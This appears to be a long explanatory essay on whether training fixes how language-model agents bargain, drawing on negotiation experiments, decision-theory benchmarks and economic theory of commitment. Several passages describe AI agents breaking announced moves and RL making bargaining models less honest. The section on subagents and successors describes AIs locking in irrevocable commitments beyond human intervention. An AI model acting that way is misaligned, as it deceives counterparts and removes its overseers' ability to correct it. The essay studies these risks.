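This single-author preprint tests models in text games with no real stakes. Each frontier model played each combination of game and opponent only once, and developers have since replaced the leading models with newer ones. Affonso planned to vary the framing of the games but did not do so at scale, so the results show how the models play when the prompt contains little more than the rules.

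### Negotiating a supply contract

In practice, agents argue and make counteroffers. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment, but only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. They take turns making offers with messages attached, and both get nothing if they don't agree within ten rounds.

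Liang and Xu compared the results with the game's equilibrium, which accounts for what the seller can infer about demand from the buyer's behaviour. In equilibrium, the two sides agree after 1.25 rounds on average. The models agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the available joint profit, but they took 2.98 rounds. After the cost of delay, they kept 66% of the possible profit, compared with 96% in equilibrium. In theory, the two sides also agree sooner when the buyer makes the first offer, but the models took about three rounds whoever went first.

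The researchers had instructed every agent to reject contracts that would lose it money, but the weakest models still accepted contracts that left one side with a loss in 19.2% of negotiations. The figure was 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for flagship models. The weaker models probably miscalculated, in which case their bad deals came from a lack of skill rather than a trained willingness to lose money.

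When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer received an average of 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Since the same model played both sides, the Qwen figure means that Qwen does better as a buyer than as a seller, not that it bargains well. Against the other companies' flagships, Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the profit as a seller. Google's Gemini-3-Pro took 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller.

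How hard these models push depends on whether the prompt makes them the buyer or the seller, and the effect of the role differs by company, so they do not seem to carry one fixed demand from one negotiation to the next. The three companies stayed in the same order when the researchers restricted communication and when they removed the cost of delay, which suggests that training produced the ordering. Company averages still obscure large differences between models, since the buyer's share among the Qwen models alone ranged from 53% to 91%.

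### Whether one model's choices are consistent

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked whether a model's default choices are stable enough to count as preferences. They tested models' attitudes to risk, which matter in bargaining because a side that holds out for more may end up with nothing.

Twelve models chose between investment portfolios described by expected return and standard deviation, and had to answer with a single letter. For the seven open models, the researchers read the logits, which are the scores that determine how likely the model is to produce each letter. For the five proprietary models, they mostly had to estimate the probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly.

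Every model preferred a portfolio that was better on both counts, and the models rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. But adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others, which should not have mattered, changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two. On a scale where 1 means no change, the models scored between 0.12 and 0.92.

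The order of the options also mattered, mainly in close decisions. Among the open models, the order never determined the choice in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was clearly better. It determined 14% of choices when a higher return came with higher risk, and 42% when the model found the two portfolios about equally attractive.

Buchanan and Foster then estimated each model's aversion to risk, using the formula

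V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where V is the value of a portfolio to the model, μ is its expected return, σ is its standard deviation and β measures how strongly the model dislikes risk. All twelve models were risk-averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. Suppose that one portfolio returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 8% with a standard deviation of 25%. By the formula, a model chooses the riskier portfolio if its β is below about 0.0053. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, at 0.004, would take the riskier one, and GPT-4o, at 0.007, the safer one.

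For some models, rewording the question mattered more than the difference between developers. The estimates for the twelve models differ by less than a factor of four. When the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B the same choices in a more compact layout, its β fell by a factor of 60, from 0.0091 to 0.00015. In the example above, it would have switched from the safe portfolio to the risky one. Gemma 4, a Google model, stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three wordings. Asking models to reason before answering reduced β by more than 40% in two of the four models tested and raised it by about a quarter in the other two.

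Buchanan and Foster got more precise results by fine-tuning two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one towards a β of 0.0001 and the other towards 0.0045. On portfolios not seen in training, the estimated β values were 0.000087 and 0.00456. A developer can thus train a model to have a chosen attitude to risk, at least for questions in the format used in training. Buchanan and Foster do not report whether the trained attitude persists under the rewordings that disrupted the original model.

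A model's attitude to investments may also reveal little about how it bargains. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimated what models value from 15 standard preference tests and, separately, from play in three games where private and shared interests conflict. The preference tests did not consistently predict play in the games, but estimates from one game helped predict play in another. Researchers who want to predict how a model will bargain should therefore observe it bargaining.

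### How far instructions shift the result

Liang and Xu gave each agent a discount factor, which sets how much value profit keeps after each round of delay. An agent with a factor of 0.4 values a deal one round later at 40% of the same deal now. Discount factors accounted for 90% of the variation in how agents divided the profit in the main design. The models' capability, the level of demand and who made the opening offer accounted for the other 10%. The calculation did not include the developer as a variable, so it does not show that prompts matter more than the choice of developer.

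A large effect is also what bargaining theory predicts. In Ariel Rubinstein's standard model of alternating offers, where both sides know everything relevant, a buyer who makes the opening offer receives the fraction

(1 − δ_S) / (1 − δ_B δ_S)

where δ_B and δ_S are the buyer's and the seller's discount factors. If both are 0.9, the buyer gets about 53%. If the buyer's falls to 0.4, the buyer gets about 16%, and if the seller's falls to 0.4 instead, the buyer gets about 94%. An agent that responds to these numbers may be applying one trained way of bargaining to different payoffs.

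The prompt can still serve as a commitment device. A business that loses money with every day of delay can tell its agent to bargain as though delay cost almost nothing, which is a form of strategic delegation. Liang and Xu found that choosing the stated cost of delay well raised the business's real payoff, although the best setting depended on the model and on whether the agent was buying or selling. In their main experiments, each agent also knew the cost stated to the other, which a real counterpart usually would not.

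Smaller changes to the set-up also affected the results. When agents could exchange numerical offers but not messages, the buyer's share for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. For Google's mid-tier and flagship models, the same restriction shifted the split towards the seller.

According to Liang and Xu, Imas, Lee and Misra's *Agentic Interactions* (2025) kept the model fixed while different people wrote the prompts, and the agents' results reproduced and even amplified the differences between those people. In a later competition, 286 participants wrote prompts for agents that conducted 182,812 negotiations, and the organisers identified prompting strategy as a major influence on the results. These findings suggest that training does not fully settle how models bargain.

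Abels and colleagues varied the instructions more systematically by assigning models 24 personas with different priorities, such as concern for the environment or for other players' payoffs. The models' play broadly reflected these priorities, but how closely depended on the model and the game.

### Which responses training settles

Training seems to determine how a model responds to another player when its prompt contains only the game's rules, including whether it reciprocates cooperation and whether it defects in the last round. Training probably also explains why many models are reluctant to insist on their own terms. But developers did not necessarily choose these habits, and instructions may override them.

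How much an agent asks for in a particular deal depends heavily on the prompt. The deployer, the business that builds the model into a product, usually writes much of that prompt, so it strongly influences any commitment the agent has when bargaining begins.

When two options are nearly equal in value to a model, the order in which they appear can determine its choice. Such near-ties may be rare in a random set of choices, but they are common in bargaining, because a skilled counterpart tries to offer just enough for the other side to accept. A model may therefore be least predictable when an offer is barely good enough to accept, which is when a commitment has to hold.

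None of these experiments isolates how a model responds to a threat, or whether it maintains a demand when the other side pushes it to concede. The claim that training fixes an agent's commitments depends more on those responses than on any measured here.

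## What remains for the deployed agent to decide

The claim that training settles how a model will bargain can look trivial, because in one sense training settles every answer the model will ever give. Everything a language model writes follows from its weights, its input and the random draws that pick each word, and training produced the weights. But any program's output is settled in this sense, so we can't learn from this who chooses a commitment.

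The claim needs a narrower sense. Let p(c, x) be the probability that the agent insists on 60, where c is what it learns about its rival's commitments and x is the rest of its input. Training trivially fixes the whole function p, but the agent has a settled response only if p stays the same when c changes. A model that insists 95% of the time when it believes its rival is still free to choose, and 94% of the time when it learns that the rival has irrevocably committed to insisting, has a settled response for practical purposes. If the second rate were 5%, the response would not be settled, even though the same weights produced both rates. A response can be random and still settled, as when a model insists one time in five whatever it learns about its rival. Because p also depends on x, a response might be settled under one deployer's prompt and not under another's.

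The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz draws a similar line on his blog when he discusses Newcomb's problem, the puzzle about a predictor and two boxes. He says that someone who commits in advance to taking one box turns his future self into an automaton, which carries out the plan and no longer decides based on its information and goals at the time. A model with a settled response to its rival's commitments is an automaton in this sense when it responds to them. A model that learns of a commitment and works out what to do about it is still deciding, even though its weights determine how its reasoning goes.

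### Three ways to train an agent for the 60–40 game

Suppose a developer trained model A to insist whatever it learns about its rival, B. Once deployed, A has no commitment left to make. If B knows about this training and can still choose, B yields and A gets 60. If B has already bound itself to insisting, both get 0.

The developer might instead have trained a fixed procedure, such as "insist unless the other side is already bound". A then yields to a rival that has bound itself, and gets 40. But a rival that knows about the procedure has an incentive to bind itself first. And if two copies of A meet and neither can bind itself, each finds the other unbound, so both insist and get 0.

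Or the developer might have trained A to reason freely about what serves its principal, the person or business it acts for. Such an agent will usually accept 40 from a rival that has already bound itself, because the alternative is nothing. If neither side has bound itself yet, A has a motive to do so first, as Kokotajlo described in his account of commitment races.

The table gives A's payoff in each case.

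| A's training | B has already bound itself to insist | B knows A's training and can still bind itself | B is a copy of A, and neither can bind itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed response: insist** | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| **Fixed procedure: insist unless B is bound** | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| **Free reasoning** | usually 40 | 60 or 40, depending on who binds first | 48 or 50, depending on how A reasons about copies |

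The free reasoner makes its own commitments, so its developer has not chosen them. With the fixed procedure, the developer has decided that A will give way to a bound rival, but A still has to judge whether its rival B is bound, and B may simply announce that it is.

Models interpret such announcements differently. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 play six games in groups of five. In each of ten rounds, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group and then moved, free to depart from its announcement. Some models treated the others' announcements as binding and some as non-binding. In mixed groups, this led to payoff differences that appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Two models with the same trained procedure might therefore act differently towards the same rival.

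The models' own reliability varied just as much. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, but 15.3% in a game where the group's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort. Opus 4.6's rate ranged from 0% to 61.9%. In the restaurant game, it broke every announcement in the first round and only 6% in the next, after it had seen the results. Some broken announcements left the whole group better off, as when Llama agents in that game announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones. Still, a rival could not safely predict what any of these models would do from its record in a different game.

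A may also be able to choose whether to find out if B is bound. Its trained procedure makes it insist unless it finds that B is bound, so by not finding out, A turns the procedure into a fixed response of insisting.

### DiGiovanni's model

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) treats choices like this one as part of the bargaining. Two agents, Alice and Bob, dispute a resource, and a time T divides their interaction into two phases. After T, each credibly tells the other what it demands and what it will do if they fail to agree, such as walk away or fight. If the demands are compatible, they split the resource accordingly. Otherwise, each does what it said it would do.

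Before T, each agent chooses a program, which is a procedure that determines its demand and fallback. The program can take information about the other side's program as input. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice's program has her demand everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise, she accepts no less than half and fights if Bob disagrees. A cruder program would be to insist unless the other side is already bound.

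T is the first time at which both agents know which single program the other has committed to. It depends on when the agents choose their programs and verify each other's, so it need not be a deadline that somebody sets. Until then, an agent can think longer, develop new ways to commit, or commit partially. For example, Alice might rule out accepting less than 50 and leave everything else open, hand her remaining decisions to a successor, or commit to following a particular decision theory. Partial commitments ease the dilemma of the commitment race because Alice can commit early to what matters most to her and postpone the rest.

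The agents can also open or close the channels through which they learn of each other's commitments. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but cannot yet prove that she has committed to it. Bob might meanwhile commit to a high demand, expecting her to learn of it and adapt. If he can see that she has closed her channel, he has less reason to make the demand, because it cannot influence her. Schelling's bargainer who cannot receive messages had the same advantage. But Bob can close his channel too, and then each may commit to a demand without knowing the other's.

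DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that only two agents interact at a time, which leaves out reputation. He does not assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, or that they have accurate beliefs about each other before T. He also leaves out the strategic choices of the agents' developers, such as whether to train AIs to be cooperative.

Putting developers into the model would add a stage before Alice makes any choice. She would enter the first phase with partial commitments that developers had made for her. One of DiGiovanni's examples of a partial commitment is strong norms of impartial bargaining in an auditable specification, which a developer would normally write. If training had fixed Alice's entire program, she would have nothing to decide before T, and T would arrive as soon as she and Bob had verified each other. A developer could also close a channel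 permanently by training a model to disregard any claim about what its rival has committed to.

The developer's interests would also differ from Alice's. Alice cares about one dispute on behalf of one principal, while her developer sets the same constraints for every copy of the model and every rival those copies will meet. A stubborn disposition that loses Alice this bargain might help the developer across many others. The reputational effects that DiGiovanni sets aside would therefore matter again.

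### Binding through subagents and successors

Kokotajlo's AIs bind themselves by altering their own code. A deployed model normally cannot change its weights, but it may be able to bind itself by acting through another system. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group focused on preventing conflict between AI systems, gives the example of an AI that deploys subagents bound to auditable instructions. If A is a free reasoner in the 60–40 game, it could start a second agent, instruct it to insist on 60 and ignore all replies, give it sole authority to sign, and show B the instructions. B would then face a fixed response that A's developer never trained.

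The delegate can be an ordinary program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* lists software code as a commitment device, along with model weights, company bylaws and constitutions. In the experiments of *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote the programs that played for them, and both sides exchanged code before play. The models wrote programs that analysed their opponents' code and adapted to it, and the best models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about such programs.

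In the 60–40 game, A could submit a program that yields if B's program is an exact copy and insists otherwise. If B submits the same program, each side gets 50. Neither side can gain by switching programs, because the other side's program would then insist, leaving the switcher with at most 40. Without programs, the even split was unstable. The arrangement is fragile because one extra space in B's code would make both programs insist.

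These devices have weaknesses. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that a rival may be unable to inspect all of the code, and that someone may modify it after the inspection. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), commitments made through AI agents may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which gives people a reason to delegate more. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tested language models that negotiated and executed their own contracts, and found that they did poorly when the two sides' positions were unequal.

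An agent that helps to create its successor has more control, because it can choose the successor's dispositions much as a developer would. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Because neither AI can verify the other's demand until some time after it is locked in, each may lock in 60% before seeing that the other has done the same. In the 60–40 game their successors would then get nothing, even if both AIs had reasoned carefully.

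The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that an escape clause would be enough to solve this problem. Each AI could commit its successor to demanding 60% unless it verifies that the other side has made an incompatible commitment. The Center's doubt is that each AI may prefer an unconditional demand, because it may expect a rival that sees the clause to exploit it by demanding more. The fixed procedure in the table has this weakness, since it earns 40 from any rival that knows about it and can bind itself in time.

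Incompatible commitments need not destroy everything. In a comment on *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a reader suggested a milder rule, under which each side destroys only part of what the other takes. Suppose both sides demand 60 and allow the other 40. Each then destroys anything the other holds above 40, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 60. If both end up with s, then

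s = 40 − ½(60 − s)

which gives s = 20. Each side still loses 30 compared with an even split, but 20 is better than nothing. In the reader's own example both sides demand 51 and end up with 47.

An agent that can bind itself through subagents or successors can add commitments that its developer never considered. The developer could limit this by training the model not to hand over authority irrevocably, but that restriction would also have to hold whatever the rival did. Little is known about how current models behave in such cases. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test when models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives.

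### Models under pressure from a committed rival

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides some evidence from 21 simulated crisis games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Payne concludes that the results support Schelling's ideas about commitment, but threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Conflict sped up when both sides had high credibility.

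Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure, which looks like a settled refusal to give in. Other behaviour depended heavily on the scenario. Claude won every open-ended game against the other two models but only a third of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game but won three quarters of those with a deadline. However, a deadline gives no information about the rival's commitments. To test for a settled response, an experimenter would have to change only whether the rival had bound itself, and the 21 games don't isolate that change because they span seven different scenarios.

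*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changed the rules of games set in scenarios such as autonomous weapons and election manipulation. It tested five kinds of intervention, which improved outcomes by up to 31%, and mediation worked best. Models evidently respond to the rules they play under. This is evidence against fixed responses in general, but it does not show how a model would treat a rival that had already committed to insisting.

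### Decision theories and bound rivals

What a free reasoner does in a bargain depends partly on its decision theory, its standard for comparing acts. Causal decision theory counts only an act's effects, while evidential decision theory also counts what the act is evidence for, which matters when the other player is a copy. In the 60–40 game, a causal reasoner takes its copy's choice as given. In the only equilibrium where both copies behave alike, each insists one time in five and gets 48 on average. An evidential reasoner expects its copy to make the same choice it does, so it yields, because it would get 50 if both yielded and 0 if both insisted.

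Both theories recommend taking the 40 when the rival has visibly bound itself to insisting. An updateless agent might still insist, if its plan called for that. Functional decision theory has the agent ask which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. It can also recommend insisting when the rival's commitment depended on predicting that output. So a model's decision theory could determine whether it gives in.

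In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a dataset, now called DTBench, of questions about situations like Newcomb's problem. Epoch AI describes 407 of the questions as having objectively correct answers and another 130 as testing a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box. Random guessing scores 40% on the questions with correct answers. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly. The best models can therefore work out what each theory recommends, but this doesn't mean that they follow any of them.

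The 2024 study also found that more capable models were more likely to take one box, according to *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*. In that post's informal test from early 2026, all seven models chose one box. When the possible prize in the closed box was cut from $1,000,000 to $1,001, only a dollar more than the open box held, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both. DeepSeek calculated that with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one box is worth about $991 on average and two boxes about $1,010. Grok 4 did the same arithmetic and stayed with one box. A handful of answers to a question about a model's "personal" view proves little, but the switch suggests at least two of the models had been responding to the size of the prize.

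Newer models state their views more firmly. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory as their preference in all 100 samples. If they acted on that preference, they might refuse to give way to a rival that had bound itself in order to exploit them. But a model can endorse a theory in discussion and still give way when it acts. Because these results cover only what models say they prefer, one participant in the discussion of the note asked for a benchmark of decisions in realistic environments.

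### When the style of deliberation is itself trained

A defender of the original claim can reply that developers also train how a model deliberates. If a free reasoner yields to bound rivals because training made it a causal reasoner, then its developer has still chosen its commitments, though less directly.

The Kimi experiment supports part of this reply. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. In one prompt, two market stalls run by the same model must each hold or slash their prices. An agent that cooperates loses 1 point and its copy gains 2. The training software sampled 16 answers to each prompt and scored each one by how many points it would earn, on average, against the others. If a share q of the others cooperate, a cooperator earns 2q − 1 and a defector earns 2q. Defection therefore scores higher whatever q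 is, and training makes it more common, even though the average score falls from 1 when everyone cooperates to 0 when nobody does. Bell and colleagues had proved a related result for value-based learners, and here a policy-gradient method had the same effect on a large language model.

The training also made Kimi 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct, based on 1,000 samples. On the DTBench attitude questions, 24 answers switched from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and 2 switched the other way. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* cautions that the researchers designed the set-up to make the effect easy to observe, and that other training might easily override it. Scoring copies on their combined points would instead reinforce cooperation, and participants in the discussion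 think AI companies probably do this when they train subagents to work together.

Training on bargaining results can also change how a model negotiates. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning for bargaining payoff made models stronger but less honest. When the researchers trained buyer and seller together, the two ended in an aggressive style rather than a cooperative midpoint. This style favoured the seller and left the pair worse off in total than untrained models.

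A developer also cannot count on the agent to correct a badly chosen style later. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that attitudes to decision theory are not self-correcting, so later AIs' incentives may depend on the attitudes of earlier AIs and people. A causal reasoner that reviews its own decision theory will judge the alternatives by what adopting them would cause, and may see no reason to change.

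All this shows that developers influence how an agent deliberates, often without meaning to, but they have not necessarily settled how it will respond. Training changed Kimi's tendencies without making its answers uniform. On one question about the two theories, the share of samples favouring the causal one rose from 12% to 25%. Even a perfectly consistent causal reasoner would act on what it learned about its rival, yielding if the rival had bound itself and insisting if it expected the rival to yield. A developer who trains an agent to reason this way leaves the agent to make its commitment at run time, and has produced something close to the agents in Kokotajlo's race.

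Training an updateless style would have the opposite effect. One participant in the Kimi discussion suggests teaching a model to think about a problem from its developer's perspective. If that means asking what the developer would have wanted before anyone knew of B's commitment, then learning of the commitment need not change the agent's answer. The response could be fixed in advance even though the agent works it out during the negotiation. The developer would have set the perspective from which the agent plans, but might not find out whether the agent plans to insist on 60 until it bargains.

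## How rivals learn what a model was trained to do

A disposition that nobody knows about has the drawbacks of a commitment without the benefits. Suppose a developer has trained model A to insist in the 60–40 game, and p is the chance that its rival, B, finds this out before choosing. If B finds out, it yields and A gets 60. If B doesn't, assume it expects A to yield, which is a fair guess since most current models play Chicken cautiously. B then insists, and both get 0.

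On average, then, A earns 60p if it is trained to insist. If it is trained to yield, B insists either way and A earns 40. Training A to insist is therefore better only if 60p is more than 40, which requires p to be more than two thirds.

That threshold depends on what uninformed rivals do. If a B that knows nothing about A insists with probability q, and a B that recognises a yielding model always insists, then insisting pays when

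p > 1 − 2/(1 + 5q)

With q = 1, the threshold is again two thirds. With q = 0.5 it is about 43%, and with q = 0.2 it is zero, because so many uninformed rivals yield anyway. But an uninformed B does best to insist if it thinks fewer than one model in five is stubborn, so the first developer to release a stubborn model faces the full two-thirds threshold.

### Instructions that the other side cannot see

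Economists first studied this problem in human agents, whose contracts are usually private. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a contract that outsiders cannot observe can commit the agent. He concluded that, in terms of Nash equilibrium outcomes, it cannot if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of employing an agent, such as getting him to work hard, and that the principal and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort.

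Intuitively, a principal who can secretly rewrite the contract will always choose whatever works best against the rival's expected behaviour. The rival knows this and plays as though it faced the principal directly. In the 60–40 game, secret instructions leave the same three equilibria as before and don't let A choose the one it prefers.

Katz also found an exception, which he thought would be the usual case. When his assumptions fail, terms adopted only to motivate the agent or share risk with him may also commit him credibly. Something similar could happen with trained models. If businesses train their purchasing agents to follow spending limits rigidly because mistakes are expensive, a seller can expect rigidity without inspecting anything. A disposition trained for another purpose may then be more believable than toughness trained for bargaining, because the rival can see why the developer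 would want it anyway.

Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, pointed out that outsiders can often see whether someone has hired an agent, even if they can't see the contract. In their example, a proposer offers a responder either $1 or $5 out of $6, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. Without an agent, the proposer offers $1 and the responder takes it. But the responder can pay for an agent and give him either a tough or a weak contract. The tough contract rewards the agent for refusing $1 or accepting $5, and the weak one rewards him for accepting either offer.

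If the proposer could read the tough contract, he would offer $5. If he sees only that the responder has hired an agent, he should still offer $5 when he thinks the probability that the contract is tough is at least four fifths, since offering $1 would then earn him at most 5 × 1/5, or $1, on average. In one kind of equilibrium the responder hires a tough agent, and in another there is no agent. Koçkesen and Ok consider the first kind more reasonable, because nobody would pay for an agent with weak instructions when they could accept $1 themselves.

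Their result requires that hiring doesn't cost too much, that only one side can delegate, and that nobody renegotiates the contract later. The inference is also weaker for AI agents because businesses use them mainly to save staff time, so a seller who meets one learns little about its instructions. A buyer who visibly pays extra for a specialised negotiating model reveals more about them.

*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes situations where unseen delegation helps, even though the players could have played for themselves. According to *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001), the earlier paper used an ultimatum game. Whether delegation helps depends on how likely the other side is to observe it, whether the game may be repeated, and whether the principal gives the agent incentives or direct instructions.

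A rival may know which deployed model it faces and have studied that model, but it rarely sees the deployer's prompt, which works like Katz's private contract. Knowing how the model was trained helps the rival only to the extent that the prompt cannot override the training.

### When the signal is slightly unreliable

So far we have assumed that B either knows A's disposition for certain or knows nothing about it. In practice B will have evidence that could be wrong. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight chance of error in what the second mover observes can eliminate the first mover's advantage.

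*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) reports an experiment with a game that shows why. A leader chooses S or C, and a follower receives a signal of that choice before making her own choice. Payoffs are in Deutschmarks, with the leader's listed first.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

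The follower does best by matching the leader's choice. If she sees that choice perfectly, the leader plays S, she plays S too, and he gets 4.80. If she can't see it at all, he does better with C whatever she plays, so both play C and he gets 3.20.

Now suppose the signal is wrong one time in a hundred. If the follower is certain that the leader plays S, she will treat any signal of C as an error and play S regardless. The leader can then switch to C without changing her response, and get 6.40. So the leader no longer plays S in any pure equilibrium, meaning one in which neither player randomises, however small the chance of error. Bagwell proved that if the follower always has a single best reply, the pure equilibria are exactly those of the game without any signal.

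Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. In one such equilibrium of Huck and Müller's game with 1% noise, the leader plays S 99% of the time. The follower always plays S after a signal of S, and about 49% of the time after a signal of C. The leader plays C just often enough that a signal of C is equally likely to be true or false, which gives the follower a reason to take it seriously. The leader earns about 4.78 on average, and 4.60 if the noise rises to 10%, so he keeps most of his advantage.

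*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends part of this reply to games with more players. Except in games with special coincidences among the payoffs, at least one outcome that sequentially rational players could reach without noise can still be approximately reached when the noise is small.

Huck and Müller's participants mostly behaved as van Damme and Hurkens predicted. In each of three versions of the experiment, 20 economics students played as leaders and 20 as followers for five rounds, with changing partners.

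| | Leaders playing S, first round | Leaders playing S, fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| **No noise** | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| **1% noise** | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| **10% noise** | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

With 10% noise, most leaders at first behaved as Bagwell predicted, and they learned to commit only as they saw how followers reacted. But learning need not lead to commitment. *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage* (Schlag and Oechssler, 2001) analysed the noisy game under many learning and evolutionary processes and found that almost all of them allow the outcome in which the first mover has no advantage.

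Bagwell's result matters less in the 60–40 game, because A insisting and B yielding is already an equilibrium there without any signal, and it remains one when the signal is noisy. The opposite outcome, in which B insists whatever the signal and A yields, also remains an equilibrium. With perfect visibility, A could count on getting 60 by committing first. With noise, A may still get 60, but only if B expects A to insist, and the signal alone cannot guarantee that B will.

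Morgan and Vardy (2013) showed in *The Fragility of Commitment* that in many standard games, if the follower must pay even a small cost to observe the leader's action, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if she could not observe it. A follower who is sure what she will find has no reason to pay, and if the leader knows that she won't check, he has no reason to keep his commitment. Testing a model properly takes time and money, so the same could happen to AI agents if everyone relied on a reputation that nobody verified. A disposition fixed by training is somewhat safer than the leader's commitment because A cannot switch mid-negotiation, but its developer can still change the disposition in the next version.

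### Which dispositions last

Over many bargains, developers will keep the dispositions that bring good results and drop the rest. The closest theory is Güth and Yaari's evolutionary approach, which Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya extended in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). They allowed every possible preference and varied the probability p that a player sees the opponent's preferences in each encounter. A player who doesn't see them knows only how common each preference is in the population.

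When p is one or close to it, only efficient outcomes can last, at least where players do not randomise. An outcome is efficient if no other way of playing would give players more when everyone used it. In the 60–40 game, if everyone insists on 60 with probability x, the average payoff is 50(1 − x²), so the efficient outcome is for everyone to yield and get 50. A population in which everyone insists cannot last, because its members get 0 against one another. Newcomers who also insisted on 60 against outsiders, but split evenly when they recognised their own kind, would do better.

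When p is zero, nobody can adjust to an opponent's preferences, so preferences that differ from material payoffs lose their advantage as commitments. Stable outcomes must then be Nash equilibria of the material game. In a single population without separate roles, the only candidate left is the equilibrium where each side insists one time in five and receives 48 on average. Under this theory, making dispositions visible would raise the average payoff only from 48 to 50, and the gain would not come from rewarding stubborn demands.

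Buyers and sellers have separate roles, however, and Tu and Juang (2018) found in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* that this changes the results. In a strict equilibrium, each side would lose by changing its choice alone. With two populations, such an equilibrium is stable at every degree of visibility if no other outcome would help one side without hurting the other. In the 60–40 game, "sellers insist and buyers yield" and "buyers insist and sellers yield" both meet these conditions. Either custom could therefore last even if nobody could see anyone's preferences, but the theory doesn't determine which will take hold.

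A rare but perfectly clear view of the opponent can matter more than frequent poor ones. Tu and Juang describe a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cheating is unstable if there is any chance of seeing the opponent's preferences, because cooperative newcomers can take advantage of the encounters in which they see whom they face. *A note on evolution of preferences* (2017) shows that all strict equilibria are stable when signals are almost uninformative, no matter how often players receive these signals. Occasional reliable inspections of a model may therefore matter more than many vague reports about its toughness.

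### Ways of finding out

A's disposition helps only if B looks for evidence of it, identifies the model it is facing, and reads the evidence correctly. If the chances of these steps are 90%, 90% and 80%, the chance that B does all three (p) is about 65%, just short of two thirds. The available sources of evidence fail at different steps.

The simplest method is to query the model. Anyone with access to a public model can run it through the 60–40 game hundreds of times under different prompts. If it insists in all of 300 independent trials, a tester can be about 95% confident that it yields less than 1% of the time in that set-up. But a real negotiation may differ considerably from the test, and Buchanan and Foster found that even a change of layout can matter. The tester also doesn't know the deployer's prompt, and a new release can overturn the results, as happened with GPT-5.4. A model's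 answer about how it would behave is even weaker evidence, since Shi and colleagues found that models often depart from their announcements.

Records of past bargains come from real prompts and real stakes. But a commitment often works by preventing threats, and the records don't show threats that were never made. If rivals never threaten a model because they expect it to refuse, its record contains no refusals and looks the same as that of a model nobody happened to threaten. A developer could also build a misleading record by having its agents hold firm in many small deals, where losing the deal matters little, before a large one in which they would give way. Most records also stay with the companies involved, which can choose what to release.

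With open weights, meaning that the developer has published the model's numerical parameters, B can run the model itself and read off the probability of insisting directly instead of estimating it from repeated trials. B still has to establish that A is running those weights, since the deployer may have fine-tuned them or may secretly be using another model. If A insists against every argument except one, B can also use the open weights to search for that argument in private, then use it against A.

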